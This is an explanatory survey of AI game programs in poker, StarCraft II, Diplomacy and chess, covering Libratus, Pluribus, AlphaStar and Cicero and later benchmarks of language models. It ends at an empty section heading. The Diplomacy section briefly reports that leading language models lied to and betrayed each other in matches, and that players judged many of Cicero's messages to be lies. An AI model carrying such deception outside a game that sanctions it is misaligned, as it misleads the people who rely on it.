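Poker researchers measure results in big blinds won per 100 hands. A strong professional usually wins about 5 (Provost, Ilenic et al., 2026, *GTO Wizard Benchmark*). Against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, the Libratus blueprint alone lost by 0.8, with a margin of error of 1.5. With real-time search, it won by 6.3, with a margin of 2.8. Search therefore mattered a great deal, as it did for AlphaGo.

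In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands of heads-up poker over 20 days against four specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, who shared $200,000 according to how well they did. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and beat each of the four individually. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands. The p-value assumes that the hands were independent, which is not quite right because both sides changed their play during the match.

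### What Libratus assumed about its opponents

An opponent model, in the strict sense, represents how a particular opponent thinks or tends to act. Libratus had no such model, although it constantly estimated which cards its opponents might hold.

This reasoning is harder than a chess search because a hidden-information position has no fixed value. Suppose Anna writes down rock, paper or scissors, and Ben then chooses without looking. If she searches one move ahead and assumes Ben will play the equilibrium, all three of her moves score zero. She might then settle on rock every time, and Ben could switch to paper and always win. The value of choosing rock depends on how often she chooses it, and the value of a bluff in poker likewise depends on how often the player bluffs.

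Earlier poker programs that searched during play calculated how likely the opponent was to hold each hand by assuming that the opponent had been following the program's own blueprint. An opponent who played differently could exploit this assumption. Libratus uses a safer method. For every hand the opponent might hold, it estimates what that hand would have earned against the blueprint, then looks for a new strategy against which the hand could earn no more.

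Brown and Sandholm tested both methods on small versions of poker, where they could calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win. In one game, the program lost 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands to such an opponent without any search, 39.7 when it searched on the old assumption, and 1.0 with the safer method. In another, the old assumption worked best, with a loss of 0.6 compared with 2.3 for the safer method. Libratus still used the old assumption once in a hand, when play first reached the third betting round.

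The only thing Libratus took from its human opponents was which first-round bet sizes they used most. Each night, it chose up to three of these sizes that its blueprint handled poorly and calculated proper responses to them. It pooled the data from all four players, and the new responses were sound against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm say that "to a first approximation" the program did not exploit its opponents. The qualification is fair because some of the overnight calculations assumed that players would keep using a particular bet size. Libratus used those results only if the players did so most of the time.

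### DeepStack and ReBeL

DeepStack, published in 2017 by a team led from the University of Alberta, also recalculated its strategy during each hand, and used a neural network to estimate values where its search stopped. It beat professionals who were not heads-up specialists. Its rivals Brown and Sandholm point out that nobody had shown it beating the best earlier programs.

ReBeL, a Facebook program from 2020, is closer to AlphaZero. It trained a value network through self-play and used it in search, but the positions the network scored included the probabilities of the players' hidden hands as well as the visible cards. Slumbot, which won the last annual competition for poker programs, in 2018, is a common opponent for such systems. Wizwand's automated results tracker, *Heads-up No-Limit Hold'em Poker on Slumbot*, lists ReBeL as beating Slumbot by 4.5 big blinds per 100 hands.

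### Pluribus and the six-player game

An equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average in two-player poker, but not with three or more players. An equilibrium ensures only that a player who changes strategy alone gains nothing by it. With two players, this also protects the opponent, because one player can lose only what the other gains. With three, one player's change can move money from the second player to the third, even if the player who changed gains nothing.

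Players may also aim for different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate this with a game in which everyone chooses a place on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many of them. If each player picks a place from a different equilibrium, they will probably end up unevenly spaced. In the negotiation game Diplomacy, equilibrium play fails with human partners for a related reason.

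Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's program for six-player hold'em, used CFR without any proof that it would reach an equilibrium or that an equilibrium would help. Their goal was to beat professionals in practice. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, less than a thousandth of the computation used for Libratus. Renting the server would have cost about $144. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors and spent between 1 and 33 seconds on each search.

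Pluribus's search allowed for opponents who might change their play later in the hand. Each could continue with the blueprint strategy or with a version of it that folded, called or raised more often. These options stood in for everything an opponent might do. They were the same kind for every player, and Pluribus did not adapt to anyone during the matches. Before acting, it also worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets would not give away its cards.

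Brown and Sandholm ran two experiments. In one, Pluribus played five professionals at a time over 12 days, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. In the other, five copies of Pluribus played one professional, either Darren Elias, who held the record for World Poker Tour titles, or Chris Ferguson, who had won six World Series of Poker events, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

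| Match | Hands | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus against four professionals separately | 120,000 | 14.7 | About 4 |
| Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against Elias | 5,000 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against Ferguson | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The Pluribus figures already include a statistical correction for luck. Even so, 4.8 is slightly less than two standard errors from zero, and Ferguson's loss alone could easily be chance. The results all favor Pluribus, so it was probably better than its opponents, but the evidence is much weaker than for Libratus. The professionals did have a chance to find weaknesses, because every player kept the same alias throughout the main experiment and they could study each other's tendencies.

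Pluribus's play also matched some of the professionals' conventional wisdom and contradicted some of it. Professionals think it is usually a mistake to enter a hand by just matching the big blind, and Pluribus gradually stopped doing this in self-play. They also advise against starting a betting round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call, but Pluribus did so far more often than they do.

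### The price of ignoring the opponent

If Anna sticks to the equilibrium in the small bluffing game, she makes $75 a hand from someone who always folds. If she noticed his habit and bluffed with every worthless hand, she would make $100. A skilled person at a table of beginners looks for habits like this, and might well win more than Pluribus would at the same table.

Brown and Sandholm give two reasons for leaving out a model of the opponent. Existing methods needed too many hands to learn an opponent's habits, except in small games. Exploiting a habit also creates a weakness. If Ben realises that Anna always bluffs, he can call every time, and her average falls to $50. Their program could therefore be superhuman at beating professionals and still earn less than it would by fully exploiting a given opponent's mistakes.

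### Language models at the poker table

General language models can explain bluffing and discuss an opponent's psychology at length, but they still play worse than specialised programs. Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker-training company GTO Wizard, had each of 14 models play 5,000 hands against the company's program, which approximates an equilibrium. The models got a text description of each hand and no outside tools. Li and colleagues tested newer models against the same program, with and without the help of rules written by expert players.

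| Player | Big blinds won per 100 hands against GTO Wizard's program |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 ± 15 |
| A program that folds whenever it can | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Slumbot, in 2022 | −19.4 ± 4.1 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert rules | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | −5.7 ± 2.1 |

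Against GTO Wizard's program, GPT-4o did no better than folding every hand, while the best later models lost by less than Slumbot had. This does not prove that they would beat Slumbot, because Slumbot played an earlier version of the program, and a player can do well against one opponent and badly against another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than any in the table, so the gap may now be smaller. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* states that no major language model has beaten the program.

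Some of the models' mistakes have little to do with strategy. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, typically by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it had a king and a queen and no pair, when it had three fours.

The models also seem to consider only the hand they hold, whereas Pluribus works out how it would play every hand it might have. Before the shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 made a second raise only when it had one of the very best hands. This is Anna's mistake of never bluffing, and an observant opponent could fold to that raise every time. GTO Wizard's program does not adjust to its opponents, so it did not fully exploit such habits, and the models could lose more heavily to someone who studied their play.

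The expert rules cut the models' losses roughly in half. An ordinary program identifies the situation from the cards and the betting, then gives the language model only the advice that applies. The rules cover about 60 betting patterns and 23 kinds of hand, and they limit the model to actions that are reasonable in that situation. Li and colleagues argue that language models have already learned the relevant ideas but fail to pick out the one that should decide a particular hand. That is plausible, though the players who wrote the rules had studied equilibrium strategies for years, so much of the improvement may come from their knowledge, as it did with Deep Blue's evaluation function.

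Other tests have the models play each other, which shows only which is best in the group. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, and GPT-5.2 earned the highest rating. OpenAI's o3 won a five-day tournament of nine chatbots, but TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that most of the chatbots struggled with bluffing and basic maths.

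A language model can also write a poker program instead of playing. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to do this and entered the programs in six-player tournaments, where those written by Claude 4 Sonnet did best. The general system finishes its work before the first hand, and a narrow program plays the game.

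## StarCraft II and Diplomacy

StarCraft II is a science-fiction computer war game. Its two players act in real time, whereas poker players take turns and choose from only a few kinds of action. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather materials to expand the base and build an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players can see enemy units only when their own units are nearby.

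A game of StarCraft II lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. At any moment a player can give several hundred kinds of order to any group of units, aimed at almost any point on the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) puts the number of possible choices at each step at about 10^26, compared with around 250 legal moves in Go.

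### Learning from human games

Vinyals and colleagues built AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays StarCraft II without explicit search. A neural network takes in everything the program has observed since the start of the game and outputs the next order. The game's three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, have different units, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each race.

AlphaStar's networks first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then trained on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of human players.

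AlphaGo Zero became stronger without human games, but AlphaStar needed them. Suppose a network has learned to fight well with ground troops. Flying units would also be useful, but only after it has constructed the right buildings and learned to control the new units. Its first clumsy attempts will lose, so training discourages them, and random experiments will almost never produce the right sequence of thousands of steps.

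DeepMind therefore kept using the human games in the next stage, when AlphaStar learned by playing other versions of itself. The program lost reward whenever its choices differed from those of the imitation network, and sometimes earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. In a smaller experiment, the version trained with all these aids had an Elo rating of 1,540, while a version trained without human data was rated 149. On that scale, a program that does nothing is rated 0 and the game's own "very easy" computer opponent is rated 418.

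### The league

Self-play can also cycle through strategies without making progress. In StarCraft II, an early attack beats a player who spends everything on workers, that player out-produces a cautious one, and the cautious player survives the early attack. A program that trains only against its latest copy may keep switching between such strategies and forget how to beat the ones it has abandoned.

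DeepMind's answer was a league. During 44 days of training, it regularly froze copies of its agents and kept them as opponents, and ended up with almost 900. Twelve agents were learning at any time, in three roles:

- Three main agents, one for each race, were the ones DeepMind meant to use. They played against each other and against frozen copies, mostly the ones that gave them trouble.
- Three main exploiters played only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. Once an exploiter beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, DeepMind added a copy of it to the league and reset it to the imitation network.
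- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

If a main agent beats a frozen opponent with probability x, the chance of choosing that opponent is proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p is a positive number that sets how strongly training concentrates on hard opponents. For example, if p = 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The agent then plays 71% of these games against the opponent it usually loses to and 1% against the one it usually beats.

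In DeepMind's smaller experiments, main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play reached 1,519, close to the rating of main agents alone, but its average win rate against the earlier version it found hardest to beat was only 46%, compared with 71% for a mixture of self-play and games against past opponents. The exploiters target AlphaStar's weaknesses as the adversary targeted KataGo's, but AlphaStar meets them in training and can learn from its losses.

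### AlphaStar against people

Superhuman speed gave earlier StarCraft programs an advantage, and some took tens of thousands of actions a minute. DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds. The program took about 110 milliseconds to react to what it observed. It also decided in advance when to look next, usually about 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to notice a surprise. Like human players, it had to move a camera around the map to see enemy units in full detail. Its peak rates of action were well below those of human players, although it could still select units and aim some orders more flexibly than a person can.

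In 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's official online ladder, which matches players of similar strength.

| Race AlphaStar played | Games won | Rating | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three versions reached Grandmaster, the highest league. Of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, about 60 were rated above the Protoss version and more than 200 above the Zerg version. AlphaStar lost 29 of these 90 games, and DeepMind did not show that it could consistently beat the best humans, so it was not superhuman in the sense that Stockfish is.

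Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes its system as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without any game restrictions. That is fair, with the small qualification that AlphaStar didn't play on every map. The game's publisher had replaced some of the maps a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind had AlphaStar play only on the four that remained. A good human player would also have to learn the new maps, but could start playing on them the same day.

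An earlier version of AlphaStar had won all ten of its games against two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz and Dario Wünsch, in December 2018. That version had no camera limit, could act more often, and played one race on one map. Wünsch was also not using his usual race. When DeepMind tried a prototype with a camera, Komincz beat it. Wünsch, who advised DeepMind and is a co-author of the paper, considered the final limits fair. He also noticed that when he did several things at once, AlphaStar did not always catch all of them.

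Most of AlphaStar's opponents didn't know who they were playing, so they had no chance to look for such weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not directly measure how AlphaStar would do against people who could play it repeatedly and search for a flaw. This limitation matters more because researchers later beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by searching for its flaws.

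### Does a league replace an opponent model?

AlphaStar's network has a memory that lasts for only one game. Within that game it can respond to what it has seen of the enemy's army, but no part of it represents who it is playing. If an opponent attacked early in five games in a row, a human would expect a sixth early attack, but AlphaStar would have no record of the first five.

The league makes up for some of this by covering many strategies in advance. An agent that has trained against hundreds of different early attacks doesn't need to know that an opponent likes them, as long as it notices the attack in time. But league training can't prepare the agent for a strategy that no league member found, or teach it which of two equally good responses would work better against a particular person. The ladder did not test this second limitation much, since people can learn little about a stranger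 they play only once.

As in poker, results in other games suggest that a program can win without an opponent model, even over a long series. Generals.io is a simpler online war game, also played in real time with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that trained for seven days on four graphics processors and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. So real time and hidden information do not by themselves prevent a program from beating the best human players.

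Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces, has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepMind's DeepNash reached human expert level by self-play without search, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third on the Gravon games site. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train and beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to find weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos guesses what the hidden pieces are before it searches,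 but it learned to guess from self-play, so in effect it assumes that its opponent arranges and moves pieces as it would.

### Self-play without human conventions

StarCraft II, as AlphaStar played it, and Stratego have two players with opposed interests, so an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War and trying to capture 18 of the 34 supply centres on the map. The game involves no luck. Every unit has a strength of 1, and another unit can add 1 by supporting it, so an army cannot drive out another without support, which often has to come from a rival. Players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, and they are not obliged to keep their promises.

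Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained the program DORA purely by self-play on versions of Diplomacy without messages. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. An opponent trained to exploit DORA beat it about 90% of the time.

In the seven-player game, DORA did well only among copies of itself. When nobody wins outright, a player's score is the square of their number of supply centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. The researchers put one copy of a program in a game with six copies of another:

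| Single player | Six other players | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet, which imitates human play | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot, which adds search to imitation | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a separate training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play starting from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play starting from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

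DORA beat the weak imitators but was below average among the stronger human-like players, and even two runs of the same training method produced programs that could not work together. The likely cause is that each program had settled on conventions that worked among its own copies. Allies in Diplomacy have to agree on which of them attacks and which supports, and a support order does nothing unless it exactly matches the attack. More self-play wouldn't fix the mismatch, because nothing in the rules favours the conventions people happen to use.

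### Staying close to human play

The remedy was to make self-play stay near human behaviour. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built on a method called piKL, which predicts what a player will do from two things: how often people choose each order in such a position, and how much it would benefit the player. In simplified form,

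probability of an order ∝ h × e^(Q/λ)

where h is the share of people who would choose it, Q is its expected value, and λ sets how far to trust human habit over self-interest. Suppose 80% of people would support an ally, which is worth 0.2, and 20% would attack the ally, which is worth 0.3.

| λ | Predicted chance of support | Predicted chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
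| 0.03 | 12% | 88% |

The value of each order depends on what the other players do, so the program repeats the calculation until its predictions for all the players are consistent with one another. It then chooses its own move with a low λ, so that it mostly pursues its own advantage while assuming that the others' play will be fairly human-like.

Two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, again without messages. They had the two highest average scores among players with more than two games. They also did more than imitate human play. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero, describes Diplodocus abandoning areas that people would consider vital in order to push into more defensible ones. It once moved early into an Austrian home centre, which players usually take as an act of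 war.

### How Cicero negotiated

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, played the full game with written messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes its two main parts, a planner and a language model. Meta trained the language model on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. For each message, another model predicted the orders the sender and recipient would give if the conversation ended there. Cicero's designers call this pair of plans an intent. The language model learned to write messages that matched a given intent, so the planner could later steer it by supplying one.

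During a negotiation, Cicero repeated these steps whenever it sent or received a message:

1. It predicted every player's orders with a version of piKL, in which the human habits depended on the conversation as well as the board.
2. It chose its own best orders against those predictions.
3. For the player it was writing to, it picked the orders that would help Cicero most from among those the player might plausibly give.
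4. The language model wrote a message to fit both sets of orders, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or harmful to Cicero's position.

In one position, Cicero, playing France, had offered to end a fight with England. If England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and pulled back its own. If England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and kept its defences in place. If England agreed but asked Cicero to leave two valuable territories empty, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies where they could defend. Cicero had no separate system for detecting lies, but it discounted a promise when the other player stood to gain enough by breaking it.

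Cicero linked its messages to its plans. Experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with its planned moves, compared with 76% for a language model that was given neither the plans nor a description of the board.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiations. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Its opponents did not know that they were playing a program. These results show strong human-level play, but they do not prove that Cicero was better than the best players.

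Of the game programs described so far, Cicero came closest to having an opponent model, because it predicted a particular player's next orders partly from that player's messages. But it modeled only how messages affected the current turn, and did not account for how a broken promise might damage a relationship later.

### How much the talking helped

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 new games in which people knew they might be facing Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them, which the researchers say strongly suggests superhuman strategy. But copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have been expected to win about 14 games if all players had been equally good.

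Cicero was weaker at conversation than at tactics. When one person suggested an order that another had not been planning, the suggestion succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's suggestions to people. People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for human messages, although the researchers' software found that Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did. As a game went on, players also became better at identifying Cicero.

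The researchers also had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games, with only some copies allowed to send messages. The best form of messaging added about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia, a middling power, added 2.8. Copies of one program already share conventions, so this probably understates how much messages help among people. Still, Cicero seems to have won mostly by choosing good moves, including moves that suited human allies.

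### Language models at the Diplomacy board

General language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave models a text description of the board and a list of legal moves, and had each play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better, but between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid. The small models were too passive. Instructions to attack raised one model's win rate from 3 games in 10 to 9 in 10, so a low score may partly reflect the prompt.

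Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reported that the best performers in matches between leading models lied to and betrayed the others. Neither test measured the models against people, and developers have since released much stronger ones. *DipLLM* (2025) instead trained a language model on Diplomacy itself. Training helped little when the model chose all its orders at once, but much more when it chose them one unit at a time.

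### Writing a StarCraft program

Language models can also write a program to play for them, as some have done for poker. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, September 2026) gives each model one hour to write a C++ program that plays the original StarCraft. The model can run practice games, read summaries of them and revise its code. Ten models wrote five programs each for a tournament that also included nine competitive programs written by people and three simple demonstration programs.

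The score is an average win rate against those twelve, scaled so that the weakest demonstration program gets 0 and Stardust, the best human-written one, gets 100. Among the models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 effectively tied for first. GPT-6 Sol was close behind, and the other seven were clearly weaker.

AlphaStar needed nearly a million human games and 44 days of league training, while a language model writes programs to play StarCraft II using its existing knowledge of programming and strategy, plus an hour of practice. These programs are as narrow as AlphaStar, and each plays only one race. The benchmark's scale is set by other programs, so a high score does not show that a program could beat a strong human player.

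## General language models at chess and protein folding

General language models raise the question of whether broad ability brings skill at narrow tasks without special training. These models can write software, translate, and explain a chess opening to a beginner. At poker, where they have a shorter record than at chess, the best of them still lost to a specialised program, though by less than earlier models had.

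A language model can produce good chess moves without playing chess well. If it can run Stockfish, it can pass on the engine's moves, and it could also write an engine to play for it. To measure the model's own ability, researchers have to make it choose each move unaided, from a description of the position or of the game so far. Aided and unaided play are not entirely distinct, because many tests give the model a list of legal moves or a second try after an illegal one.

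### Early results, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 people found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model meant for writing ordinary English, could play chess. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, a casual player, wrote that it could beat him. GPT-4, which is better at most other things, could not finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves.

Three years later, the old model still has the highest chess rating of any model that answers without reasoning first, according to *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard that tests models against chess programs of known strength. It is rated 1643, while GPT-4 is rated 6, below the 400 of a program that picks legal moves at random. The random program never plays an illegal move, whereas GPT-4's first choice was legal only 87% of the time, or about five illegal attempts in a 40-move game. A model gets one retry after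 an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game.

In 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, held a chess tournament for eight language models, which OpenAI's o3 won, according to the chess news site Chessdom. The organisers also ran more than 40 games between each pair of models, using text alone, without tools or any check that moves were legal. Kelly reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings by early 2026. As in poker, such matches only rank the models against one another.

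*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) first tested models against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn a model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. The 15 models trained to reason at length before answering won 45% of their games on average, while the other 29 won 0.7%. In 72% of their games, those 29 lost because they failed to follow the instructions, for example by never producing a valid move. The researchers then matched some of the best models against a chess engine with adjustable strength. The strongest model, o3 on its low reasoning setting, reached a rating of about 758 on a scale tied to Chess.com, slightly above the site's average player.

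In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had language models play one another and two fixed opponents in more than 800 games. None of the models could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateurs rated about 1100, and a few did worse than random play, even though most of the models received a list of the legal moves. Maia-1100 itself plays at about 1600 on Lichess, probably because the most common human move in a position is usually better than the move one particular amateur would choose.

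The ratings in this study are comparable only within its own pool of players, because every player starts at 1500. Maia-1100 was rated 2220, o3 1948 and the random player 1524, which would be a respectable amateur rating on Lichess.

The research institute Epoch AI (2025) asked models for the best move in chess positions where Stockfish finds only one best move. In December 2025, every frontier model got less than 40% right.

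### Ratings of current models

The newest models play much better, although some of their ratings rest on only a few games. These are figures from the Lichess-based leaderboard in November 2026:

| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
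| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 2124 | 1845–2403 | 6 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| Maia-1100 | 1628 | Fixed | 537 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| Random legal moves | 400 | Fixed | 2,003 | 100% |
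| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |

Lichess ratings tend to be higher than FIDE ratings. The leaderboard's rough conversion puts Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2130 FIDE, the level of a very strong club player, and GPT-6 Astra at about 1760, the level of a fairly strong one. Either would lose almost every game to Stockfish. Results against engines may also overstate the models' strength, because a human opponent could look for weaknesses and exploit them, as Pelrine did with KataGo.

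Illegal moves have become rare, but models still attempt them more often than a person who knows the rules would. A model whose moves are 99.8% legal attempts an illegal move in about one in 13 games of 40 moves, and a model whose moves are 98.2% legal does so in about half of them.

Language models' chess ability has not improved along with their general ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, has a lower chess rating than a model from 2023. Google's models play chess much better than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but are not generally considered that far ahead at other tasks. These differences may partly come from how much chess each company includes in training, which the companies do not publish. The ranking can also change with the test used.

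### Why the same model rates 1149 and 2201

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from February 2026, is rated 1149 on ChessBench, a benchmark run by the engineer Benjamin Brumfield. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), a paper from Princeton University, gives it a rating of 2201. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 2201 would score 99.8% against one rated 1149.

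The ratings of 2201 and 1149 came from games against different opponents. The Princeton researchers played each model against eight engines with Lichess ratings from 1978 to 2865, four games against each. By the Elo formula, a model rated 2201 would score about 10 points out of 32, nearly 9 of them against the three weakest engines. With only 32 games, the margin of error is about 175 rating points either way. The 1149 comes from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of the benchmark's results that Anthropic's Claude wrote for a blog post by jonathan (2026), *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*. The summary does not name ChessBench's opponents. According to the summary, the benchmark's ratings may not be interchangeable with FIDE's.

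Illegal moves can lower a model's rating much more than one might expect. ChessBench gives each model a "coherence" score, which is the share of its moves that were legal multiplied by the share of its games that had no illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.81, so up to 19% of its games may have included an illegal move, which the summary treats as a forfeit. A model that forfeited 19% of its games and won all the others would score 81%, which would put it about 250 points above its opponents. If those opponents were rated around 900, the model couldn't get much above 1150, however well it played.

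This would also explain why ChessBench's ratings are so close together. GPT-5.5 trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 30 points on ChessBench, where it is rated 1119, but by more than 1,600 on the Lichess-based leaderboard, where its best rating is 523. The Princeton paper does not report what happened when a model chose an illegal move.

The prompts probably matter as well. The Princeton prompt gave the current and earlier positions and asked for a detailed analysis of candidate moves before the final choice. The leaderboard prompt gives the position in two formats, the moves so far, and the model's own previous reasoning. ChessBench's prompt seems to have been harder to answer correctly. According to the summary, Claude Opus chose a legal move 8% of the time without a list of legal moves and 73% of the time with one. On the leaderboard, every version of Claude Opus chose a legal move at least 85%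 of the time without a list. This gap suggests a problem with the format of the question or answer more than with chess.

The summary's stronger conclusion is that language models cannot maintain an internal model of the board, but the experiment with Claude Opus doesn't establish this. A model could know where the pieces are and still fail to work out which moves are legal, a possibility acknowledged later in the summary.

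Of the two ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2201 is probably closer to its strength on the Lichess scale, since its leaderboard rating, based on games against different opponents, is 2178. But the ratings for GPT-5.6 Sol differ widely, with 2071 in the Princeton paper and 1587 on the leaderboard, both on its high setting. It may have reasoned for much longer in the Princeton games, which often cost more than $15 each, while the cost listed on the leaderboard is at least $1.20.

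### KinGPT and the case for pattern matching

Several teams have trained language models on chess data to improve their play, and they often cite puzzle scores as evidence that the models understand the game. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested this evidence by building KinGPT, a model too simple to understand much. KinGPT has 25 million parameters, reads text one character at a time, and cannot hold a conversation. It was trained only on chess positions paired with their best moves. Most of its 13.4 million training positions came from Lichess puzzles, and Tang removed any that appeared in the test.

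KinGPT solved 74.5% of puzzles that end in checkmate within three moves. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter language model that another team trained on chess games, websites and commentary, solved 16.1%, or 38.6% with ten attempts per move. KinGPT also found the right first move in 70.3% of puzzles on 20 themes, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The second comparison is less exact because C1-4B's puzzles were not public and Tang had to sample new ones from the same themes.

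Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the high puzzle scores of chess-trained language models. Every puzzle contains a winning tactic, and a model can learn to spot the common ones without being able to play. The Princeton researchers' results support this, since C1-4B solves about half of such puzzles but lost all 32 of its full games.

Tang also trained a version of KinGPT only on positions from Stockfish's games against weakened copies of itself. This version solved 2.1% of the puzzles and chose a legal move 28% of the time. Its low puzzle score may be due to not having trained on puzzles, or to having about 240 times fewer positions to learn from.

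KinGPT's success proves that a model can get a high score by narrow means, but not that the larger models got theirs the same way, or that KinGPT only matches patterns. Leela's network also learned from positions and moves, and it shows internal signs of look-ahead. Tang does establish that a puzzle score alone can't show how a model solves the puzzles.

### QUEEN joins a language model to a chess network

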